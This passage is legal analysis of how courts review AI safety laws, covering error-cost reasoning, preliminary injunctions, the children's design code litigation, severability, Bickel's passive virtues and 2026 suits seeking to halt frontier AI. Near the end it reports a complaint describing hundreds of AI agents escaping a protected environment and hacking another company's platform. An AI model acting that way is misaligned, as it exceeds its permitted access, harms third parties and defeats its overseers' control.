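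Most legislators, like most judges, are not engineers. But legislators have staff and committees and can consult anyone, while a judge depends mainly on what two opposing sides choose to show her. Legislators can also amend a law when they learn more. These advantages justify judicial deference only if legislators use them, as Congress did when it held three years of hearings before passing the 1992 Cable Act. If a legislature passed an AI bill without hearing from anyone who had tested a model, it would have no better claim to expertise than the judge, and she could discover the omission from the legislative record without understanding how a neural network works.

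Judges also regularly decide technical disputes, such as those over patents on drugs and computer chips. They can hear expert witnesses and appoint their own. The faults that have defeated AI laws so far were mostly not technical. Judge Mendez did not need to know how deepfakes are made to see that California's required label would fill the screen in many videos.

Ignorance should make a judge modest about whether a particular test detects a model that would help make a pathogen, because she is badly placed to decide that. It should not make her modest about whether a statute lets an official block models for the political views in their output, which she is well placed to decide.

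### Harm that nobody can undo

A legislature can repeal a bad law that a court wrongly upholds, but if a court wrongly strikes down a good law and someone uses a published model to start an epidemic, no later ruling can reverse the deaths. Judge Warren reasoned this way when he compared a delayed magazine article with a nuclear war. Developers also distinguish reversible from irreversible threats, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the two kinds under separate headings when it covers the internal use of the company's models.

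The harm done by restricting AI can also be hard to reverse. If a law delays a medical discovery by three years, patients who die in the meantime cannot benefit from it. Censorship may hide the facts that would persuade voters to end it. The risk of irreversible harm from AI counts in a law's favour only to the extent that the law would prevent that harm. For example, requiring developers to publish a summary of their training data would not stop an epidemic, though it may have other benefits.

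Economists and lawyers often compare such mistakes by their expected cost, which is the size of each loss multiplied by its probability. The following figures are invented. Suppose a law lets an agency block the release of any model that fails a safety test. If the danger is real, the law will prevent a net $100 billion of harm, and a judge who voids it causes that loss. If the danger is not real, the law only keeps useful products and lawful speech from the public. That costs $1 billion, and a judge who upholds the law causes that loss. Call the probability that the danger is real *p*:

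- Expected loss from voiding the law: *p* × $100 billion
- Expected loss from upholding it: (1 − *p*) × $1 billion

Suppose wrongly voiding a law would lose $100 billion and wrongly upholding it would lose $1 billion. If the probability that voiding it would be wrong is 2 per cent, voiding has an expected loss of $2 billion and upholding has an expected loss of $0.98 billion, so the judge should uphold the law. At 0.5 per cent, the figures are $0.5 billion and $0.995 billion, so she should void it. The expected losses are equal at a probability of 1 ÷ (100 + 1), or just under 1 per cent. In general, this threshold is the loss from wrongly upholding the law divided by the sum of the losses from wrongly upholding and wrongly voiding it.

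Other invented figures give very different answers:

| Loss if the judge wrongly voids the law | Loss if she wrongly upholds it | Uphold if the probability of real danger exceeds | Choice at 2 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 billion | $1 billion | 0.01 per cent | Uphold |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | 1 per cent | Uphold |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | 9 per cent | Void |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | 9 per cent | Void |
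| $1 billion | $1 billion | 50 per cent | Void |

The flipping point ranges from one in ten thousand to one in two, and a judge has no reliable way to choose among these rows. The fourth row could describe either a smaller danger or a law that would prevent only a tenth of the original $100 billion danger.

Nobody knows *p* either, and even well-informed people disagree about how close a danger is. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A judge who had read both documents would still have no number to put into the formula. She also couldn't easily assign a value to lost speech, and a low value would favor the state.

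The example is more useful for comparing kinds of law than for deciding a case. Suppose a reporting duty costs the public $10 million if it proves needless, but prevents $1 billion of harm if the danger is real. It is worth keeping if the probability of the danger is above about 1 per cent. That threshold is the same as in the original example, although the harm is a hundred times smaller. Supporters of cheap, narrow rules can therefore defend them without predicting a global catastrophe. A ban on whole classes of model costs far more if it is mistaken, so its supporters have to show that the danger is larger or more likely.

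Each level of scrutiny assumes that one kind of judicial mistake is worse than the other. When Scalia put the risk of uncertainty on California, he was in effect treating it as worse to wrongly uphold a limit on speech than to wrongly strike one down. Rational-basis review assumes that wrongly striking down a law is worse. Because these assumptions apply to whole classes of law, they will be wrong in some cases, but they spare judges from inventing numbers.

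### Laws born of fear

In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the law professor Gregory Dickinson doubts that AI is any different from earlier technologies. He argues that people greet a new technology with wonder, then fear it, then legislate, and that the resulting laws tend to protect established companies and discourage experiments.

His most telling example is the printing press. The Catholic Church at first called printing a "divine art", but after the Reformation it required authors to get approval before publishing and drew up an index of forbidden books. The English Crown already punished seditious authors, sometimes by burning them, but printers could distribute countless copies before officials caught anyone. The Crown said that "extreme times" called for extreme measures and required a licence in advance. People who want officials to review model weights before release make the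 same argument.

Dickinson finds the pattern in smaller scares too. In 1899 the *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* warned that magazines were spreading a "brain-rot contagion". In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile crime. A Senate subcommittee held hearings, and publishers adopted a strict code to avoid government regulation. Scalia used some of the same history in *Brown*, listing earlier panics about dime novels, films, radio dramas and comics.

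Dickinson would leave most new problems to general principles such as the duty to take reasonable care, which judges have applied to one technology after another. In his example, late nineteenth-century courts asked whether a lift's owner had built and maintained it carefully, as they would have asked about any other hazard. Legislatures still went on to regulate details such as the strength of the ropes and the qualifications of operators. Dickinson accepts that new legislation is sometimes sensible but wants it to be "rare, modest, and general".

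The history is a fair warning, especially about speech, but it is less convincing as a forecast for all technologies because the examples are mostly scares that now look silly. In 1937 more than a hundred Americans died after taking a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Few people now see that law as a product of panic. Even the lifts are a mixed example, since Dickinson himself describes the early machines as unreliable, "often with catastrophic consequences".

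His alternative also works best for limited harms that someone can pay for. A negligence suit comes after the injury, and a company that had contributed to thousands of deaths might not have enough money to compensate the victims. The prospect of a suit encourages care in advance, but less so when the possible damage exceeds everything the company owns.

For a constitutional case, it matters more that Dickinson addresses most of his argument to lawmakers. A legislature can pass a hasty, clumsy law without violating anyone's rights, and a judge who struck it down for being hasty or clumsy would be replacing the legislature's policy with her own. Judges also make the common law he prefers, but this does not raise the same difficulty because a legislature can change the common law with an ordinary statute. His history gives a judge reason to examine a frightened legislature's claims about speech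 closely, but not to presume that every new safety law is unconstitutional.

### When an emergency could excuse anything

American courts have a bad record when they weigh the severity of a possible catastrophe against its improbability. In 1950 Learned Hand, hearing an appeal by leaders of the Communist Party, wrote that judges should ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justified a restriction on speech. The Supreme Court adopted his formula in *Dennis v. United States* (1951) and upheld the convictions of eleven party leaders for conspiring to advocate the government's overthrow. Under this formula, overthrow was such a grave harm that even a remote chance of it outweighed their speech. In 1969 the Court adopted a stricter test for incitement, so a remote danger is no longer enough to justify restricting speech.

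Hand's formula has the same weakness as the error-cost example. Anyone allowed to assume a large enough disaster can justify any restriction, however unlikely the disaster is. On this reasoning, a claim that AI could kill everyone would support banning models, books about how to build them and criticism of the bans.

Governments, like companies, may hide or misstate the evidence about a danger. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court accepted the army's claim that it could not quickly separate loyal from disloyal Japanese Americans on the West Coast, and upheld an order excluding them all. In 1983 a federal judge vacated Fred Korematsu's conviction after researchers found that the government had withheld reports contradicting the army. In the TikTok case the government submitted classified evidence that the company's lawyers could not see, and the justices said they had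 not relied on it. Judges in AI cases should also avoid relying on secret evidence wherever they can. If they cannot, because disclosing it would show someone how to build a weapon, they could let lawyers with security clearances examine it for the challenger.

A judge can take catastrophic risk seriously without accepting every rule the state defends on that ground. She can require the state to name the disaster it fears, explain how a model could contribute to it, and show how the rule would interrupt that process. Fear of an engineered epidemic can support a rule against giving people instructions for making a pathogen, but not a rule against a model criticizing the health department, because stopping the criticism would do nothing to prevent the epidemic.

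## What a court can order and how a legislature can respond

A judge who finds that an AI safety law violates the Constitution must still decide what to order. She could bar the state from enforcing any of it against anyone, or excuse one company from one clause. Either order overrules elected legislators, but the second leaves nearly all of the law in force. How strongly Bickel's objection applies therefore depends on how much of the law the order blocks, for whom and for how long.

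An injunction forbids officials to enforce a statute, but the statute stays in the code until the legislature repeals it. In 2024 Arizona's highest court held that prosecutors could again enforce an abortion ban from 1864, because the US Supreme Court had overruled *Roe v. Wade*, and legislators hurried to repeal the ban. A blocked AI law could likewise become enforceable again if later justices read the First Amendment differently.

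### Suspending a law before a final ruling

Much of the litigation over AI laws has concerned preliminary injunctions, which block a law while the case continues. The Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute about naval sonar and whales. The challenger must show four things:

1. It will probably win the case.
2. Without an injunction, it will probably suffer harm that a later ruling cannot repair.
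3. The balance of hardship between the two sides favours it.
4. An injunction would serve the public interest.

In free speech cases, a company that meets the first point by showing it is likely to win usually meets the others too. Judges treat even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable, and they see little public benefit in enforcing a law that is probably unconstitutional. A company can therefore get a statute suspended long before a trial by persuading one judge, often on written evidence, that it is likely to win. Judge Frank's refusal to block Minnesota's nudification ban, which he based on xAI's delay, is unusual in giving the other points so much weight.

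Blocking a law also harms the state. Chief Justice Roberts wrote in 2012 that a state "suffers a form of irreparable injury" whenever a court stops it from enforcing laws its people's representatives have passed. This makes Bickel's objection part of the test, as a harm the judge must weigh. But every state that defends a statute can claim the same injury, so a judge cannot use it to tell good laws from bad ones. At most, it is a reason for the judge to demand a convincing case on the first point.

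### The children's design code

California's children's design code shows what these orders do to a statute over several years. The legislature passed the code unanimously in 2022 to protect children's privacy and safety online. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued before it took effect. Judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked the whole code in 2023. The Ninth Circuit lifted most of her order in 2024, keeping the block on the risk assessments, and sent the case back. She blocked the whole code again in 2025, and the Ninth Circuit again lifted most of her order on 12 March 2026, in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, an opinion by Judge Milan Smith.

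| Part of the code | Result in March 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of which businesses the code covers | Injunction lifted | NetChoice had not shown how the definition affects the full range of businesses |
| The duty to estimate users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children | Injunction lifted | The evidence did not show that the duty restricts speech |
| Limits on using children's data, and on "dark patterns" (designs that manipulate users' choices) | Still blocked | Vagueness |
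| The remaining provisions | Injunction lifted | The legislature might have wanted them even without a clause the court had already blocked |

Both sides claimed the ruling as a victory. NetChoice says five of the six substantive provisions it challenged are still blocked, while EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026) describes the injunction as reversed "in large part". Both descriptions are accurate, because NetChoice counts only the provisions it challenged and EPIC is referring to the whole statute.

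Many of the blocked provisions took effect on 3 April 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (2026). The legislature had passed them about three and a half years earlier. No court had reached a final judgment that they were unconstitutional, so for Bickel's purposes the delay was a large part of what the voters' representatives lost.

Legislatures drafting AI laws can learn from the vagueness ruling. The code forbade companies to use a child's data in ways they had reason to know were "materially detrimental" to the child's well-being. California offered clear examples, such as connecting a child with an abuser. Judge Smith replied that the hard cases were lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings, and that a company with millions of young users might be liable for the reaction of any one of them. California also borrowed the phrase "best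 interests of children" from family law, where a judge studies one child's circumstances. A company designing a product for every child has no such facts. A statute that required chatbots to serve "the best interests of users" would be vague for the same reason.

### Why it is hard to attack a whole law

A company can bring an as-applied challenge, which attacks a law's use against that company, or a facial challenge, which attacks the law in all or most of its uses. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court set a demanding test for facial challenges under the First Amendment. A judge must first work out which people and activities the law covers. She must then decide which uses of the law violate the First Amendment and whether they are substantial compared with the legitimate ones. The challenger has to supply the evidence for both steps.

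NetChoice failed at both. The code lists six signs that children are likely to use a service, any one of which brings a business under the code. NetChoice argued that the whole code restricted speech because applying this definition meant examining a service's content. But two of the signs depend only on how many children use the service, so the code might cover a ride-hailing or payment app because teenagers use it, whatever its content. NetChoice had not addressed such businesses. Its motion also gave only one sentence to as-applied claims, which could have supported a narrower order.

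*Moody* partly answers Bickel's objection, since a legislature no longer loses a whole statute merely because some of its applications are unconstitutional. But those applications may stay in force until somebody affected by them can afford to sue. The Ninth Circuit has acknowledged that it might be "unrealistic" to expect a challenger to examine every service a broad internet law covers.

Laws about frontier models will probably get less protection from this rule. SB 53's heaviest duties fall on a few companies that make similar products, so a challenger could easily describe nearly every application of the law. The Ninth Circuit was also willing to block the design code's risk assessments on a facial challenge, because they raised the same problem for every business they covered. A developer would argue that SB 53's summaries of catastrophic risk do the same. A safety law that imposes one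 uniform duty on a few companies looks well targeted, but it is also easier to challenge as a whole.

### Cutting out one clause

A court that finds one clause invalid can sever it, blocking that clause and leaving the rest of the law in force. State law governs whether a court may sever part of a state statute. In California, the remaining text must make grammatical sense and still work, and the legislature must have been willing to pass it without the missing clause.

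The dispute over the design code concerned a grace period that originally gave companies 90 days to correct a violation after the attorney general notified them. The code's text tied this period to the risk assessments, so the Ninth Circuit blocked both in 2024. NetChoice then argued that the rest of the code had to be blocked too, because legislators would never have passed it without the grace period. It pointed out that the bill had no grace period on 1 August 2022, that legislators added one of 45 days on 11 August, and that they passed the bill only after extending the period to 90 days on 22 August.

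Judge Smith found this inconclusive. Legislators had made other changes on the same dates, including exemptions for broadband providers, and any of those could have won votes. He also explained that the legislature would obviously have preferred the whole law to part of it, so judges should ask instead whether it would have preferred part of the law to nothing. The court left that question for Freeman to reconsider.

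Severing the invalid parts of a statute usually preserves more of what the majority enacted than voiding all of it, but it can leave a law that no legislator voted for. The design code, for example, is harsher without its grace period, with penalties of up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. SB 53 could also end up in a form no legislator voted for if a court struck down the requirement to publish risk summaries but kept the duty to report accidents. Legislators can add a clause saying that they want the valid parts to survive, which in California creates a presumption but does not bind the court. Legislators can also rewrite what is left by an ordinary vote.

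### Who gets the benefit of an order

Until 2025, a single federal trial judge could sometimes stop the government from enforcing a rule against anyone in the country. Three judges issued such universal injunctions against President Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States. In *Trump v. CASA*, the Supreme Court held, six to three, that federal judges probably have no power to issue them. Justice Barrett wrote that when the executive has acted unlawfully, "the answer is not for the court to exceed its power, too." An order may give complete relief to the people who sued but should go no further.

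If a trial judge blocked AB 2013 at xAI's request, then, OpenAI and Anthropic would normally still have to publish their summaries. That reduces the countermajoritarian difficulty, since the law would still bind almost everyone the legislature meant it to cover. The result is also odd, because a company that complied without suing would have to keep disclosing information while its rival did not. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that the decision leaves people who have not sued without protection from unlawful policies. Her objection applies more to a satirist or a small website than to a frontier developer with a legal department.

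*CASA* matters less than it first appears to. The Court left class actions available, and an association can still sue for its members. More importantly, the decision limited only whom an order protects and did not change the force of precedent. If the Ninth Circuit held in a published opinion that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment, every federal trial judge in California would have to follow that ruling, and any other developer could quickly get its own order. *CASA* mainly keeps one trial judge from suspending a law for everyone before an appeals court has considered it.

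### Bickel's reasons to wait

Bickel believed that the Supreme Court could void a law, uphold it, or "do neither". He called the ways of doing neither the "passive virtues". The Court can decline to hear an appeal, or dismiss a case because the challenger has suffered no injury or the dispute is not yet ripe. It can also rule on a ground that sends the question back to the legislature, such as vagueness or an official's lack of authority.

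Bickel valued these devices partly because he did not think upholding a law was neutral. When the Court upholds a statute, many people take the ruling as an endorsement of the policy, even if the justices meant only that the Constitution permits it. By waiting, the Court can avoid that endorsement and let public debate continue. One of his examples was *Poe v. Ullman* (1961), in which the Court dismissed a challenge to Connecticut's ban on using contraceptives because the state almost never enforced it. He thought the justices could have gone a little further and held that a law so long ignored could not be enforced until the legislature passed it again.

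Judge Bernal's refusal to block AB 2013 on a thin record only partly fits this model. The refusal lets the law produce experience, as Bickel wanted. By the time of a trial, both sides will know how much detail California demands and whether customers use the summaries. But Bernal chose a First Amendment test and made a preliminary finding under it, so he did not avoid the constitutional issue. He also had to rule on xAI's motion, whereas the Supreme Court can refuse an appeal.

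Waiting also had a different effect in Connecticut, where the state was enforcing its law against almost no one. AB 2013, by contrast, binds xAI while the courts deliberate, and any secret the company publishes in the meantime cannot be made secret again. The Ninth Circuit's vagueness ruling on the design code is a closer match. It gives California a chance to clarify the law without deciding whether a clearer rule would be valid.

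Bickel wanted the Court to follow principle strictly whenever it decided a constitutional question, but to choose for reasons of prudence when to decide one. The constitutional scholar Gerald Gunther attacked this idea in *The Subtle Vices of the "Passive Virtues"* (1964), summing it up as "the 100% insistence on principle, 20% of the time." He argued that the rules about which cases a court must hear are also law, so judges who bend them for convenience are not showing restraint. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books similarly wrote that Bickel tried "to have his constitutional law both ways".

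*Naim v. Naim* shows the harm that avoiding a ruling can do. In 1955 and 1956 the Court twice avoided ruling on Virginia's ban on interracial marriage because the justices feared worsening resistance to *Brown*. Bickel defended the decision to wait. Couples lived under the ban for eleven more years, until the Court unanimously found it unconstitutional in *Loving v. Virginia* in 1967.

Gunther's objection is right about a judge who decides that a case is "not ready" because the politics are awkward. It is much weaker against the burden of proof for an injunction or *Moody*'s rule on facial challenges, which also delay constitutional rulings but set a standard that judges can apply to every litigant. Those rules are principled only if judges apply them evenly. If courts excused thin evidence from states whose AI laws they liked and held it against states whose laws they disliked, they would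 be using the passive virtues to choose policy without admitting it.

### What a legislature can do after it loses

The quickest response is to pass a narrower law. In April 2010 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on depictions of animal cruelty because it was broad enough to cover hunting videos. By December Congress had replaced it with a ban limited to obscene videos of people torturing animals, and an appeals court later upheld the new law. Minnesota could similarly narrow its nudification ban by adding a knowledge requirement and credit for good safeguards. But a legislature that drops every disputed clause may end up with a law too weak to be worth having.

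Legislators can also build a better record. They can take evidence from people who have tested models, pay for controlled trials and explain in the statute why milder measures would fail. This helps most where a court found the danger plausible but unproved. Time may also help. In 2004 the Supreme Court kept in place an injunction against a federal law that pushed pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, partly because filtering software might work just as well. In 2025, after the internet had changed greatly, it upheld a Texas law requiring such checks.

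If the problem is forcing a company to publish its opinions, the state can ask for a confidential report to a regulator instead. That should be easier to defend than a publication requirement, but the public could not read the report. A legislature could partly make up for this by having the regulator publish its own assessment, since the First Amendment does not stop a government from speaking for itself. Readers would then have to trust the regulator's judgment about evidence they could not see.

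A constitutional amendment is the last resort. Amendments have reversed Supreme Court decisions only a handful of times, as when the Sixteenth Amendment allowed a federal income tax in 1913. Attempts more often fail, as with flag burning. The Court held in 1989 that the First Amendment protects flag burning, Congress responded with a new statute against it, and the Court struck that down in 1990. An amendment to allow bans fell one vote short in the Senate in 2006. No AI disclosure rule is likely to get even that much support, so in practice a state that loses in the Supreme Court will have to work within the ruling.

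### Countries where legislators have the last word

Other democracies let judges review laws for rights violations but make their rulings easier to reverse. In Canada, section 33 of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, known as the notwithstanding clause, lets a legislature declare that a law will operate despite certain Charter rights, including freedom of expression. The declaration lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it, and Canadian legislatures must face an election within that time.

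If California had this power, it could restore a training-data law that a court had struck down. Legislators would have to vote openly to override free expression, and voters could punish them for it before the override came up for renewal. The power would largely resolve Bickel's complaint that a current majority cannot reverse the judges.

Canada's notwithstanding clause could also protect the laws Ely most distrusted. In June 2021 a judge struck down Ontario's limits on political advertising by outside groups in the year before an election. The legislature used the clause to restore them within a week. The Supreme Court of Canada struck them down again in 2025, by five votes to four, this time under the right to vote, which the clause cannot override. A Canadian legislature could similarly shield a ban on election deepfakes from a free expression claim, but a judge might still ask, under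 the right to vote, whether the ban kept voters from hearing what they needed to know.

Canadian courts have not settled what judges may declare about a law once a legislature has used the notwithstanding clause. Saskatchewan's appeal court held that they may still declare that the law limits rights, as Langlois' *UR Pride case* explains. The Supreme Court of Canada is considering a challenge to Quebec's Bill 21, which relies on the clause and bars some public employees from wearing religious symbols. The court heard the appeal and reserved its decision on 26 March 2026, according to its *Appeal Heard* (2026). The docket in *English Montreal School Board v. Attorney General of Quebec* listed no judgment as of 9 November.

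In Britain, as Waldron noted, a statute survives a ruling that it violates human rights. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, judges must first try to read the statute in a way that respects rights. Only if that fails may the higher courts issue a declaration of incompatibility. In December 2004 Britain's highest court declared that detaining foreign terrorism suspects without trial violated their rights, but the detention power remained in force until Parliament replaced it in March 2005. Judges declared the ban on voting by convicted prisoners incompatible in 2007, and Parliament has never amended it.

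Under the British system, a company that won a free expression case against an AI licensing scheme would still need the licence. The court would publicly find that the scheme violated the company's rights, which might persuade Parliament to add deadlines or an appeal. This works well for a dispute about how much a developer must disclose, where legislators can reasonably disagree with judges and the company has plenty of political influence. It works poorly when the licensing agency has silenced a critic of the government, because the critic needs relief from the same politicians who benefit from the silence. American courts protect the critic at once, but a mistaken ruling for the company is very hard to undo.

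### Asking a judge to halt frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California court in San Francisco, seeking restrictions that no legislature had passed. *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that they want the judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on that date, and to bar AI systems from running research into more capable AI by themselves.

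The nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful and unfair business practices. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly protected environment and hacked another company's platform. It then quotes the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. The nonprofits also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, a harm to the health or comfort of the community. They say they were harmed themselves because they had to divert money and staff from other work, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

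Elected officials have made related requests. In September Florida's attorney general asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that eight states sued in October for an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, and Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) found no ruling in the nonprofits' case.

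An order in favor of the nonprofits would not raise Bickel's countermajoritarian difficulty. The judge would be applying a statute that California's legislature enacted rather than striking one down, and legislators who disliked the result could pass an ordinary law permitting frontier AI development.

Similar doubts about the judge's role still arise, because "unfair" is so broad that she would be making most of the policy herself. The legislature considered the dangers of frontier models when it passed SB 53, and it chose to require reports and safety frameworks rather than a halt. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), California's highest court warned that judges applying this law may not impose "their own notions of the day as to what is fair or unfair", and held that they may not condemn conduct the legislature has permitted. The nonprofits can fairly answer that the same decision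 distinguished permitting something from merely failing to ban it, and that SB 53 does not say developers may build whatever they like. Their claims about hacking are stronger, since breaking into computers is already a crime.

The US Supreme Court expressed a related doubt in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), when several states asked federal judges to cap power companies' greenhouse gas emissions as a public nuisance. The Court unanimously refused because Congress had given that job to the Environmental Protection Agency, which was better equipped for it than a judge. That ruling concerned federal law and does not bind a California court, and no federal agency has comparable power over frontier AI. But the Court's concern about judges' competence applies here too. To enforce the order the nonprofits want, a judge would have to decide whether each new model was "more capable"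 than the last, even if it was better at mathematics but worse at hacking. A narrower order, such as one requiring a developer to contain agents that had already escaped, would be much easier to justify and supervise.

Many judges may not want the task of regulating AI. In the Law360 headline *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, the lawyers' answer is "Not So Fast." At a discussion covered in Law360's *Federal Bar Discussion Looks At Courts' Role In Regulating AI*, the chief federal judge in San Francisco's district asked whether Congress's "inability to pass laws" would leave the courts "to figure out how we're going to do this."

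The companies could also argue that an order against releasing new models is a prior restraint that violates the First Amendment. If a court rejected the suit because the word "unfair" does not cover the companies' conduct, Congress and the states could still pass their own pause. If it held that the Constitution protects the development of more capable models, legislatures could not pass one either, and the countermajoritarian difficulty Bickel described would arise again.
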